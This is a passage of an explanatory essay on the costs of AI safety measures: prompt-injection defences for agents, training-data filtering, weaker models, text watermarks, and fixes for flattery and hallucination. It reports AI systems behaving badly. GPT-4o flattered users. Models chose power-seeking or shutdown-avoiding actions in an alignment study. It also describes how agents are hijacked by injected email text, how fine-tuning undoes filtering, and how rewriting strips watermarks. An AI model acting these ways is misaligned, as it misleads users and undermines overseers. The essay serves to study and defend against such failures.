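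Planning is also much harder for these agents. The plans Foerster and colleagues used averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half the steps were there only in case something went wrong. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard test.

Other gaps come from how people build and combine the systems. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track which data is secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents can each be secure on their own but insecure together, because one agent may pass on text from an email as part of its instructions to another. They closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by only another 3.2 points.

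"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, states that prompt injection is not fully solved. Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules, and users who receive too many approval requests start approving everything. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. An ordinary user could surely make a similar mistake on the thirtieth approval request of the day.

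### The plumber's assistant

Meta's rule is cruder than CaMeL and easier to apply. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy text.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

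An attacker who wants to steal private data needs an agent with all three properties, because the attack has to get an instruction in, reach the data and send it out. Meta says an agent should not do a job that requires all three without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. Suppose the assistant works for a plumber, and a stranger writes that her boiler has broken and asks when he can come. Ideally, the assistant would read her message, check the plumber's calendar and reply offering Thursday at ten, which would use all three properties.

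If the plumber gives up A, the assistant reads messages only from people he already trusts. It can remind regular customers about their annual service and rearrange their appointments, but it never sees the woman's enquiry.

Giving up B means the assistant can read her message and reply, but can't access his calendar, customer records or old emails. It can tell her that he repairs boilers, but not when he is free or what he charged her neighbour for the same job.

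Without C, the assistant can read her message, find a free hour and draft an excellent reply, but the plumber has to approve it before it goes out. He is working under a sink, and by the time he looks at his phone, she may have called someone else.

Each version would stop a malicious email from getting the assistant to send his customer list to a stranger, but would leave him with part of the work he wanted the assistant to do. The best version for him depends on his business. A plumber with plenty of regular customers might happily give up A, while one who has just started out depends on strangers.

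An agent may sometimes change its properties partway through a task. Meta says an agent could search the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This would let the assistant look up the price of a new boiler before opening the plumber's accounts, but wouldn't help it reply to the woman. Meta admits that some uses in high demand are hard to fit within the rule, such as background agents, where stopping for approval is disruptive. It also warns that a user may approve a dangerous action without looking, and that an agent following the rule can still make ordinary mistakes or give out false information.

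### A switch in the settings

Confirmation prompts are the most familiar restriction. In one popular code editor, for example, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot Chat can read material without approval but needs the user's approval to do anything else. This keeps every ability available, but the user has to spend time and attention on each prompt, which means doing a little of the work they were trying to delegate.

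OpenAI went further with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits or turns off live web access, Agent Mode, the research tool Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February, at first for organisations such as businesses, schools and hospitals. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. Browsing in Lockdown Mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so a malicious page cannot get ChatGPT to send private data to an attacker through a request to a live site. The software enforces these limits even if the model follows an injected instruction.

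ChatGPT can still be misled in this mode, and an organisation's administrators can choose to leave some routes open by keeping apps that their staff depend on. OpenAI says the mode reduces the ways an attack could get information out, a more modest claim than that it prevents prompt injection.

OpenAI describes the mode as "not necessary for most users". Instead, it labels certain features "Elevated Risk", including internet access for its programming agent, and lets users decide whether to use them. The company says that some of these risks "aren't yet fully addressed" by the industry's safeguards. OpenAI thus admits that the problem is currently unsolved, but David C goes further and says it may remain so.

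### What the switch reveals

OpenAI has built a restriction that makes it much harder for a malicious web page to get ChatGPT to reveal private information from a user's connected files. The company trusts the restriction enough to offer it to hospitals, but has chosen not to impose it on everyone else. An outsider who finds that the attack works on ChatGPT's normal settings would therefore be wrong to conclude that OpenAI knows of no such defence.

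OpenAI is also fairly open about what users lose, saying the mode suits moments when they will "trade elements of product functionality for stricter product guardrails". It leaves the mode off by default, having judged that most users would not make that trade. They might be right, since someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners has little worth stealing. The head of a large company, however, may have secrets that justify doing without Agent Mode. Comparing what a developer offers different customers can therefore reveal a fix that is missing from its default product.

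The switch doesn't show what users would choose if they understood the danger, because many people never change a default setting and most have probably never heard of prompt injection. A hijacked email assistant could also harm the user's friends, who had no say in the setting, by leaking what they had written or sending them fraudulent messages.

An obvious objection is that Lockdown Mode works only by giving up what agents are for, since Agent Mode is one of the features it turns off. On this view, the restriction avoids prompt injection by not using the agent, and the problem remains unsolved in the only sense that matters to people building agents.

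People who recommend restrictions often concede that these limit what agents can do. A 2025 paper with authors from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere proposed several safer designs, which constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", according to the passage Willison quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). David C likes the principle, from an exchange on social media, that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. The Record reports that the principle's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C also advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

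The reply is right about the plumber, who wants an assistant that reads strangers' messages, knows his business and answers without asking him. Nobody knows how to build one that injected instructions can't mislead. The reply is much less convincing for the many jobs that don't need all three properties. An agent that summarises public research for a student doesn't need her private files, so she loses almost nothing by denying it access. CaMeL and Randori also show that there are options between fully trusting an agent and not using one, although CaMeL's stricter version loses a lot of useful work.

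For some jobs, any restriction that prevents the failure also prevents the agent from doing the job. An agent told to pay whatever a file says will pay a false bill in that file. A human clerk with the same orders would too, and businesses have long protected themselves with payment limits and second signatures. Those measures also work on agents, but a person still has to provide the second signature.

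## Removing abilities: filtered training data and weaker models

Refusal training and safety classifiers are meant to stop users from reaching dangerous knowledge, but they leave it in the model. A developer can instead remove that knowledge from the training data, since users can't get a model to reveal something it never learned. Or the developer can sell a model too weak to do much harm.

Removing knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone with a copy can delete the classifier. They can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on text they choose.

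### How a filter works

A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a large model to check cheaply. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*. First, software searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the training set, as about 92 per cent did. A small language model trained to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology then scores the rest, and the developer removes any document that scores above a threshold. The developer can replace the removed documents with other text so that the main model trains on as much as before.

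Suppose the homework company trains its own model on 100 million documents, of which 10,000 would help somebody make a poisonous gas. Its word list flags 95 per cent of the harmful documents and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Its classifier then checks the flagged documents and labels 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful. These figures are invented.

| Filter | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless removed per harmful |
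|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 9,500 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 105 |
| Word list, then classifier | 9,025 | 975 | 50,000 | 5.5 |

A chatbot filter that blocked 105 harmless questions for every harmful one would annoy the people asking them. Users might not notice the loss of a million harmless documents from the training data, because those documents make up only 1 per cent of it and most of the information in them appears elsewhere.

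As with false refusals, though, the losses fall mainly on one subject. If the training set has a million harmless documents about chemistry, the word list might remove 600,000 of them, or 60 per cent. Adding the classifier cuts that loss to 3 per cent, assuming it makes mistakes as often in chemistry as in other subjects, but almost doubles the number of harmful documents left in the training set.

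### What filtering cost in practice

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered version, they used the word list alone, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. For another version, they added the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents there.

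Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. The computing needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and in one format they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, such as common sense and knowledge of 53 school and university subjects outside biology. They warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss.

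The filtering also withstood much more tampering than earlier methods, which attackers could undo with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of undoing the safeguard at less than $100. The attacker would also need suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the bigger obstacle, since the test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

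A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this until the researchers combined the summaries with fine-tuning. An attacker could therefore give a filtered model a search tool to look up the missing information. The researchers point out that the attacker could also read the search results directly, which limits how much the model adds. But the model could presumably still help a beginner by explaining a difficult paper.

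Anthropic ran a similar experiment and found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge, compared with 33.7 per cent for the unfiltered model, or about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Its scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction in harmful knowledge because they measure it from the 25 per cent that guessing would score. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment can't show how much filtering would remove from a model with extensive knowledge of weapons.

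Chen and colleagues' work also shows how a filter can fail without anyone noticing. They tried six kinds of classifier on sample documents written by a language model. The best one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a much smaller classifier had flagged. The model filtered this way did slightly *better* on the harmful questions than an unfiltered model. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the samples, and they used the small classifier alone instead.

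### Narrow and heavy filtering

In these experiments, a filter aimed at weapons or a few risky areas of biology had very little downside. A developer who wanted more protection could lower the threshold for removing data, or remove a whole subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities, because the models they could train, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any. They hid individual words and phrases rather than deleting whole documents, so an article about farming could lose a sentence about disease and keep the rest.

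The largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one told a user that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects.

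When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, hiding words removed less knowledge of biology than deleting documents did, so the new method improved the trade-off. But Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. A chatbot company also needs its models to know medicine, because nobody would want health advice from a model that didn't, however safe it was.

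The same problem arises with knowledge that really is dangerous. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes what its members do about severe risks. It gives the example of research on pathogens, which helps people develop vaccines but could also help them modify a virus. Knowledge of computer security can also be used to help or to harm. Removing all such material, according to the Forum, "would severely degrade model usefulness". Chen and colleagues found that when their filter was too aggressive, the model's performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

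Some developers have accepted heavy filtering of a subject that few of their users need. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They report that the makers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large sets of viral data. A chemist who designs enzymes for washing powder loses almost nothing, but a vaccine designer may lose most of what she wanted from the model.

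Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models with different amounts of viral data removed. In one medium-sized model, leaving out only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11 per cent of the training entries. Leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8 per cent, more than forty times as much, but reduced the model's ability to predict viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much, so the narrow filter provided most of the protection. Fine-tuning undid all of this protection, restoring even the largest model's ability for under $80.

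Cost is a good explanation for why a general chatbot still has knowledge of virology, since removing it would lose the developer biologists and doctors as customers, but a much poorer explanation for why a chatbot has a particular recipe for a nerve agent.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering can also target how a model behaves. Training data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them may learn that AI systems behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the one that would suit an AI system that wanted power or wanted to avoid being shut down.

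| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about AI behaving well | 9% |

The filter flagged over 9 per cent of the training documents but helped far less than adding text equal to about 1 per cent of the training data. The added text also cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on another set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching text. The advantage persisted after ordinary safety training.

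O'Brien and colleagues had already suspected that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere. They cite two other teams who removed toxic text from training data and found that their models sometimes became easier to jailbreak.

Tice and colleagues write that developers are more likely to use safety techniques with a low safety tax. They didn't test this on any developer, but the same assumption makes cost a rival explanation for unfixed failures. They consider their own method inexpensive. It needs no new training algorithm and works nearly as well when the developer adds the text only in the last 1 per cent of training.

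The researchers call the tax "minimal", which is a little generous. Across seven tests of ability, the models with added text scored on average 2 to 4 percentage points below the 49 per cent baseline. In the version with the text added throughout, scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training. But a company that advertises its models by their test scores might object to losing 4 points. It also wouldn't know what it was getting in return, because the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from behaving well in a real job.

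### Why a cheap filter might go unused

If narrow filtering is cheap, something other than cost must explain why some models still have dangerous knowledge. The simplest explanation is that developers do filter, but outsiders can't tell. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, especially for hazardous biology, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Maiwald and colleagues say filtering is widespread, citing Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among their examples.

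Developers reveal very little about these filters. O'Brien and colleagues found several who mentioned filtering, but none who explained exactly what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. When a chatbot gives out a dangerous recipe, its developer may have used no filter or one that missed relevant material, or the chatbot may have found the recipe through a web search. The argument from non-adoption depends on knowing that a developer has not deployed a fix, which an outsider can't establish here.

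Filtering also takes longer to introduce than a safety classifier, which a company can add to a finished model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in under three weeks. A company can't remove documents from a model already trained on them, so a filter invented today has to wait for the next model trained from scratch. The old model may stay on sale for a year or more. This explains a delay, but not why a developer would train several new models without filtering the data for any of them. It applies even less to the method of Tice and colleagues, which a developer can add near the end of training.

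A developer may also doubt that filtering will work on its own models, which are far larger than those in the experiments. The early evidence on size is encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model might combine pieces of ordinary science to work out how to make something harmful. Until somebody publishes results at full scale, filtering is arguably a proposed fix for the largest models rather than a known one.

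The Forum says its members rely more on safeguards added after training for a similar reason, which is that they can implement and assess these "more reliably" than methods such as making a finished model forget. A company that runs its model on its own computers can use those safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model needs filtering much more, because users can remove nearly every other safeguard. Yet O'Brien, writing separately on LessWrong, says he has seen little about data filtering from developers of open models.

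A developer that gives its model away can spend more on even a cheap filter than it gains from filtering. If the filter adds one per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, the developer spends an extra $1 million, and it may never learn who misuses the model.

### Selling a weaker model

The surest way to avoid a dangerous ability is to use a model too weak to have it. The homework company could replace its chatbot with a small model that can explain fractions but can't follow a chemical synthesis. No jailbreak would get a working recipe out of it, because it doesn't know one and couldn't figure one out. But it also couldn't help with advanced chemistry homework, and customers pay for new models mainly because they can do things the old ones couldn't. Dung and Mai's example of stopping at the AI of 2010 is the extreme version of this approach.

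A weaker model is a certain fix only for abilities it lacks. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, the older model that took over Fable 5's blocked requests, could find the same software flaws. A weaker model can also make other failures worse. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested injected instructions, attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-4.1 than against the more capable Claude Fable 5.

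Anthropic has tried to weaken a model in a single subject, cybersecurity. Earlier in 2026 it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to prevent misuse, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. It then released Claude Opus 4.7 more widely. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" this model's cybersecurity abilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi's review of Anthropic's safety documentation, summarises the result as a model ahead of its predecessor in general but similar to it in cybersecurity, and well behind Mythos.

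That is consistent with a successful effort, but Opus 4.7 might have improved little in cybersecurity anyway. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the effort could confirm that the effort worked.

Holding back a stronger model is expensive, especially when a company has rivals. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only six to twelve months, so a company that waits may lose its lead and still delay the spread of the ability only briefly. Anthropic waited only a short time before it put Fable 5 on general sale in June, relying on classifiers instead.

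## Losing users: text watermarks, flattery and admitted ignorance

Some fixes leave a model as capable as before but give people a reason to stop using it. Students might avoid a chatbot if teachers could identify its writing. Other users might miss the compliments if a company made its chatbot less flattering, or lose patience with one that kept saying it didn't know. Companies seldom publish how many users they expect to lose by adding a safeguard, so outsiders rely on leaks, surveys and guesses.

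### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but software can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". A model could continue with "grey" or "overcast", and ordinarily a random number settles which. With a watermark, a secret key settles it. Anthropic uses a version of a method from Google DeepMind, which in simplified form works like this:

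1. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is and draws two candidates according to those odds. "Grey" and "overcast" come up often, and "sugary" almost never does.
2. Software combines the secret key, the last few words and each candidate to give the candidate a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look random.
3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text, and a coin toss settles ties.
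4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key recalculates the score of every word and adds up the scores.

The scores depend on the preceding words, so the model picks "grey" in some sentences and "overcast" in others, and on average it uses each as often as it would without the watermark. An earlier method, from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, changes the model's word probabilities slightly by favouring a random set of words at each step. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* reports that this has a negligible effect on quality.

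Suppose the homework chatbot writes a 200-word answer in which 130 words score 1. Unmarked text would average 100. A detector that flags totals of 117 or more would catch this answer and wrongly flag about 1 per cent of human writing.

Now suppose a pupil edits the answer. If each score depends on a word and the three before it, changing one word can change four scores. Replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves about 32 per cent of the scores intact (0.75 to the fourth power), and the rest become random. The last column below gives OpenAI's results for its watermark, textGrain, on passages of 400 tokens, as reported in Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*.

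| Words replaced | Average total, invented example | Texts caught, invented example | Texts caught, OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 120 | 68% | 66% |
| 25% | 109 | 16% | 17% |

The close match is partly luck, since OpenAI's passages were longer and its method is different. But in both cases the mark fades because changing one word also spoils the evidence from the words near it.

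Short passages also give a detector less evidence. In another of OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 95 per cent of 400-token passages but only 80 per cent of 200-token ones. Some passages can hardly carry a mark because there is so little choice of wording. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the key can't change it without causing an error. Much computer code and mathematics also leaves little choice.

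### The watermark that OpenAI held back

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the family of methods to which Claude's watermark belongs. Academic versions followed in 2023. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues) describes one that leaves the model's odds unchanged. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a watermark for ChatGPT had been ready for nearly a year but OpenAI had not released it.

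Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective" and resistant to simple paraphrasing. In a company survey, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. OpenAI also gave reasons for holding the watermark back that were unrelated to losing users. People could defeat it by having another AI model reword the text, and it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT as a writing aid. The headline's "Scraps" is a little strong, because a spokesperson quoted by BTW Media said OpenAI was taking a "deliberate approach" while it researched alternatives.

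The survey is unusually direct evidence of a commercial cost, but it recorded only what people expected to do, and those who expected to use ChatGPT less might not leave altogether. The 99.9 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the passages were and how often the detector flagged human writing.

Some of the users OpenAI stood to lose were presumably those the watermark would have caught, such as pupils who hand in ChatGPT's essays as their own. These pupils would have a strong reason to switch to a rival, so a watermark that is more useful to teachers is likely to drive away more users.

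Google went ahead with its text watermark, SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, its 2024 paper in *Nature*, reports that Gemini was already using the watermark. In a trial covering nearly 20 million responses, Google had compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that the watermark did not spoil the writing, but weak evidence about OpenAI's worry over losing users, because someone rating a recipe isn't thinking about whether a teacher could trace it. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, so losing some chatbot users would hurt its revenue less than OpenAI's.

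### The European deadline

The EU's AI Act changed the incentives. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported that this group included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The 7 per cent figure in Desmarais's article is the maximum fine for practices that the Act bans outright.

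Anthropic announced in August that its new models would carry a text watermark, and said this was to comply with the Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed older models as marked, as far back as Claude Opus 3. On several of these, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

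OpenAI took longer to introduce marks for text than for images and audio. When it backed the EU's voluntary code of practice in June, its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) listed marks for images but none for text. OpenAI added marks for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and on 5 October it announced marks for text "in the EU, to comply with the EU AI Act".

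Text from ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex will carry the watermark by default only in the EU. Software developers elsewhere can switch it on for certain models. The Indian Express's *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reported that the rollout would take a few weeks and cover all plans. In a guide dated 6 November, Timewell (2026) still could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. The legal deadline has since passed, but OpenAI is initially giving its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, so ordinary users in Europe can't easily check whether their text is marked.

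A student in Lyon is therefore due to get marked text from ChatGPT because the law requires it, while a student in Chicago gets unmarked text. OpenAI clearly knows how to mark text, so a gap in its knowledge can't explain the difference.

But this doesn't prove that fear of losing users explains the unmarked text in Chicago. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and says that people are still working out its benefits and responsible uses. A company that sincerely doubted the value of watermarks might also add them only where the law required it. The survey makes the commercial explanation plausible, but it was at least two years old when OpenAI made its 2026 decision, and OpenAI has not said whether or how the survey influenced that decision.

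### Whether the method was good enough

OpenAI could also argue that it lacked a watermark it liked. In Gumbel-max, a popular earlier design, the key completely determines each word, so a chatbot tends to give identical answers to identical prompts. With textGrain, a developer chooses how much of the model's randomness the key uses and leaves the rest to chance, which is an improvement for users who press "regenerate" to get a different answer. But the drawback of the earlier design only weakly explains why ChatGPT had no text watermark for two years, since Gemini was using one throughout.

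The extra variety makes the mark harder to find in edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out when any detector could succeed. In a text of *n* tokens, *n*^(−*p*) is the share of positions that still carry the mark after editing, and *n*^(−*q*) is the chance that the next token is not the most likely one. The basic form of textGrain is detectable in long texts only if *p* + *q* < ½. For Gumbel-max, the condition is 2*p* + *q* < 1, which allows heavier editing.

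For example, suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the most likely next token always has a 90 per cent chance, so *q* is ¼. Gumbel-max can then be detected if edits leave at least about 3 per cent of the positions marked, but textGrain needs about 10 per cent. These figures ignore constant factors, which could matter a lot at this length. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy watermark that preserves as much unpredictability as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so a better compromise may be possible. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text in its own tests, but as of November outside researchers had only just gained access and had not begun to evaluate it.

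Critics have also complained about the quality of the writing. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All About Writing* objects that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. Writers do care about the difference between "grey" and "overcast", but a model without a watermark also uses a random number to make many such choices. The objection is therefore mostly to how language models write. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected the claim that watermarks make the writing worse.

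### Rewriting the text

How much was known about watermarks before the Act depends on the problem they were supposed to fix. By 2024, developers could use them to identify a few hundred words copied unchanged from a chatbot, though with some missed passages and false alarms. No adequate fix is known that also works on text someone has deliberately disguised.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but that a full rewrite will. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes a free tool that automatically strips out hidden data and rewords text, and that gained thousands of endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. Translation and repeated paraphrasing also severely weaken the watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls how it picks words,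 so they can leave the watermark out.

The threat of a fine has led providers to add watermarks, but none that survive rewriting. This is some evidence that nobody has such a watermark, but the evidence is limited because the Act requires robust marks only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a provider can comply without developing one.

The Act also hasn't shown whether 30 per cent of users would cut back. Anthropic offers its detector to some outside organisations, including educational ones, but most teachers can't run either company's detector on a pupil's essay, so few pupils have reason to leave ChatGPT over a watermark. The companies have sensible grounds for caution, because a school that checked 1,000 honest essays with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly suspect about ten pupils. OpenAI gives its watermark's limitations as a reason for restricting access, and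 the restriction also protects it from the loss its survey predicted.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised almost anything they told it, including terrible business ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout, and took about a day to restore an earlier version.

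OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the researchers' word for flattery. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in small trials liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery and released the update anyway.

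Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users in the trials were more likely to come back to this version every day. They also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to it, but that OpenAI gave more weight to the return figures. This account relies on people inside the company who spoke to reporters, since OpenAI has not published those figures.

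OpenAI may have released the flattering version because users visited more often, but it still withdrew that version within days. A fix was available because the company still had the previous model. Once the flattery became a public embarrassment, keeping it was worse for the company than losing the extra visits.

The restored version still flattered people, though less, and it is harder to explain why this milder flattery lasted. People often rate agreement highly, so a model that learns from ratings will learn to agree with them, and nobody has a perfect way to separate answers that help from answers that merely please. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which training models to sound warm made them more likely to endorse false beliefs, so with present methods, a company that wants less flattery may have to accept a colder chatbot.

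In August 2025, OpenAI said its new model, GPT-5, had cut flattering replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent in a test designed to provoke them. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. In October, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and the company set a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

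OpenAI may have left some flattery in place to keep people coming back, but this is an inference. The protesters missed GPT-4o for many reasons, and OpenAI had cut flattery substantially despite the risk of annoying them. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That would have been several hundred thousand people, but a far smaller share of users than the uproar had suggested.

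### Saying "I don't know"

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models do this partly because developers train them to. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of guessing somebody's birthday correctly therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance.

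The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* then expects this many points from answering:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with 60 per cent confidence then loses 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

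OpenAI published a comparison of two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, that gives an idea of the price.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one and only slightly fewer right ones. The models differ in other ways, so abstention may not account for the whole change. But the comparison shows that a developer can sell a model that declines to answer far more often, and that such a model can still give nearly as many correct answers. Under the usual scoring, though, the older model scores two points higher.

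Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, replied that users would not accept it. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (*The Conversation*, 2025), he imagines ChatGPT answering "I don't know" to 30 per cent of questions and predicts that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon it. He recalls an air-quality project in Salt Lake City in which people paid less attention to displays that showed uncertainty, even when the confident displays were wrong. He adds that measuring a model's uncertainty properly takes extra computing, which is worthwhile in medicine or finance but expensive for a cheap consumer product.

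Xing's prediction is an inference, since he had no data on people leaving a chatbot because it abstained. The air-quality displays offer some support, but people who glance at a pollution reading have less at stake than someone asking about a drug dose. The 30 per cent also looks too high for ordinary use. He bases it on Kalai and colleagues' analysis of uncertain facts in training data, like obscure birthdays. Much of what people ask ChatGPT to do, such as rewriting an email, doesn't call for a factual answer.

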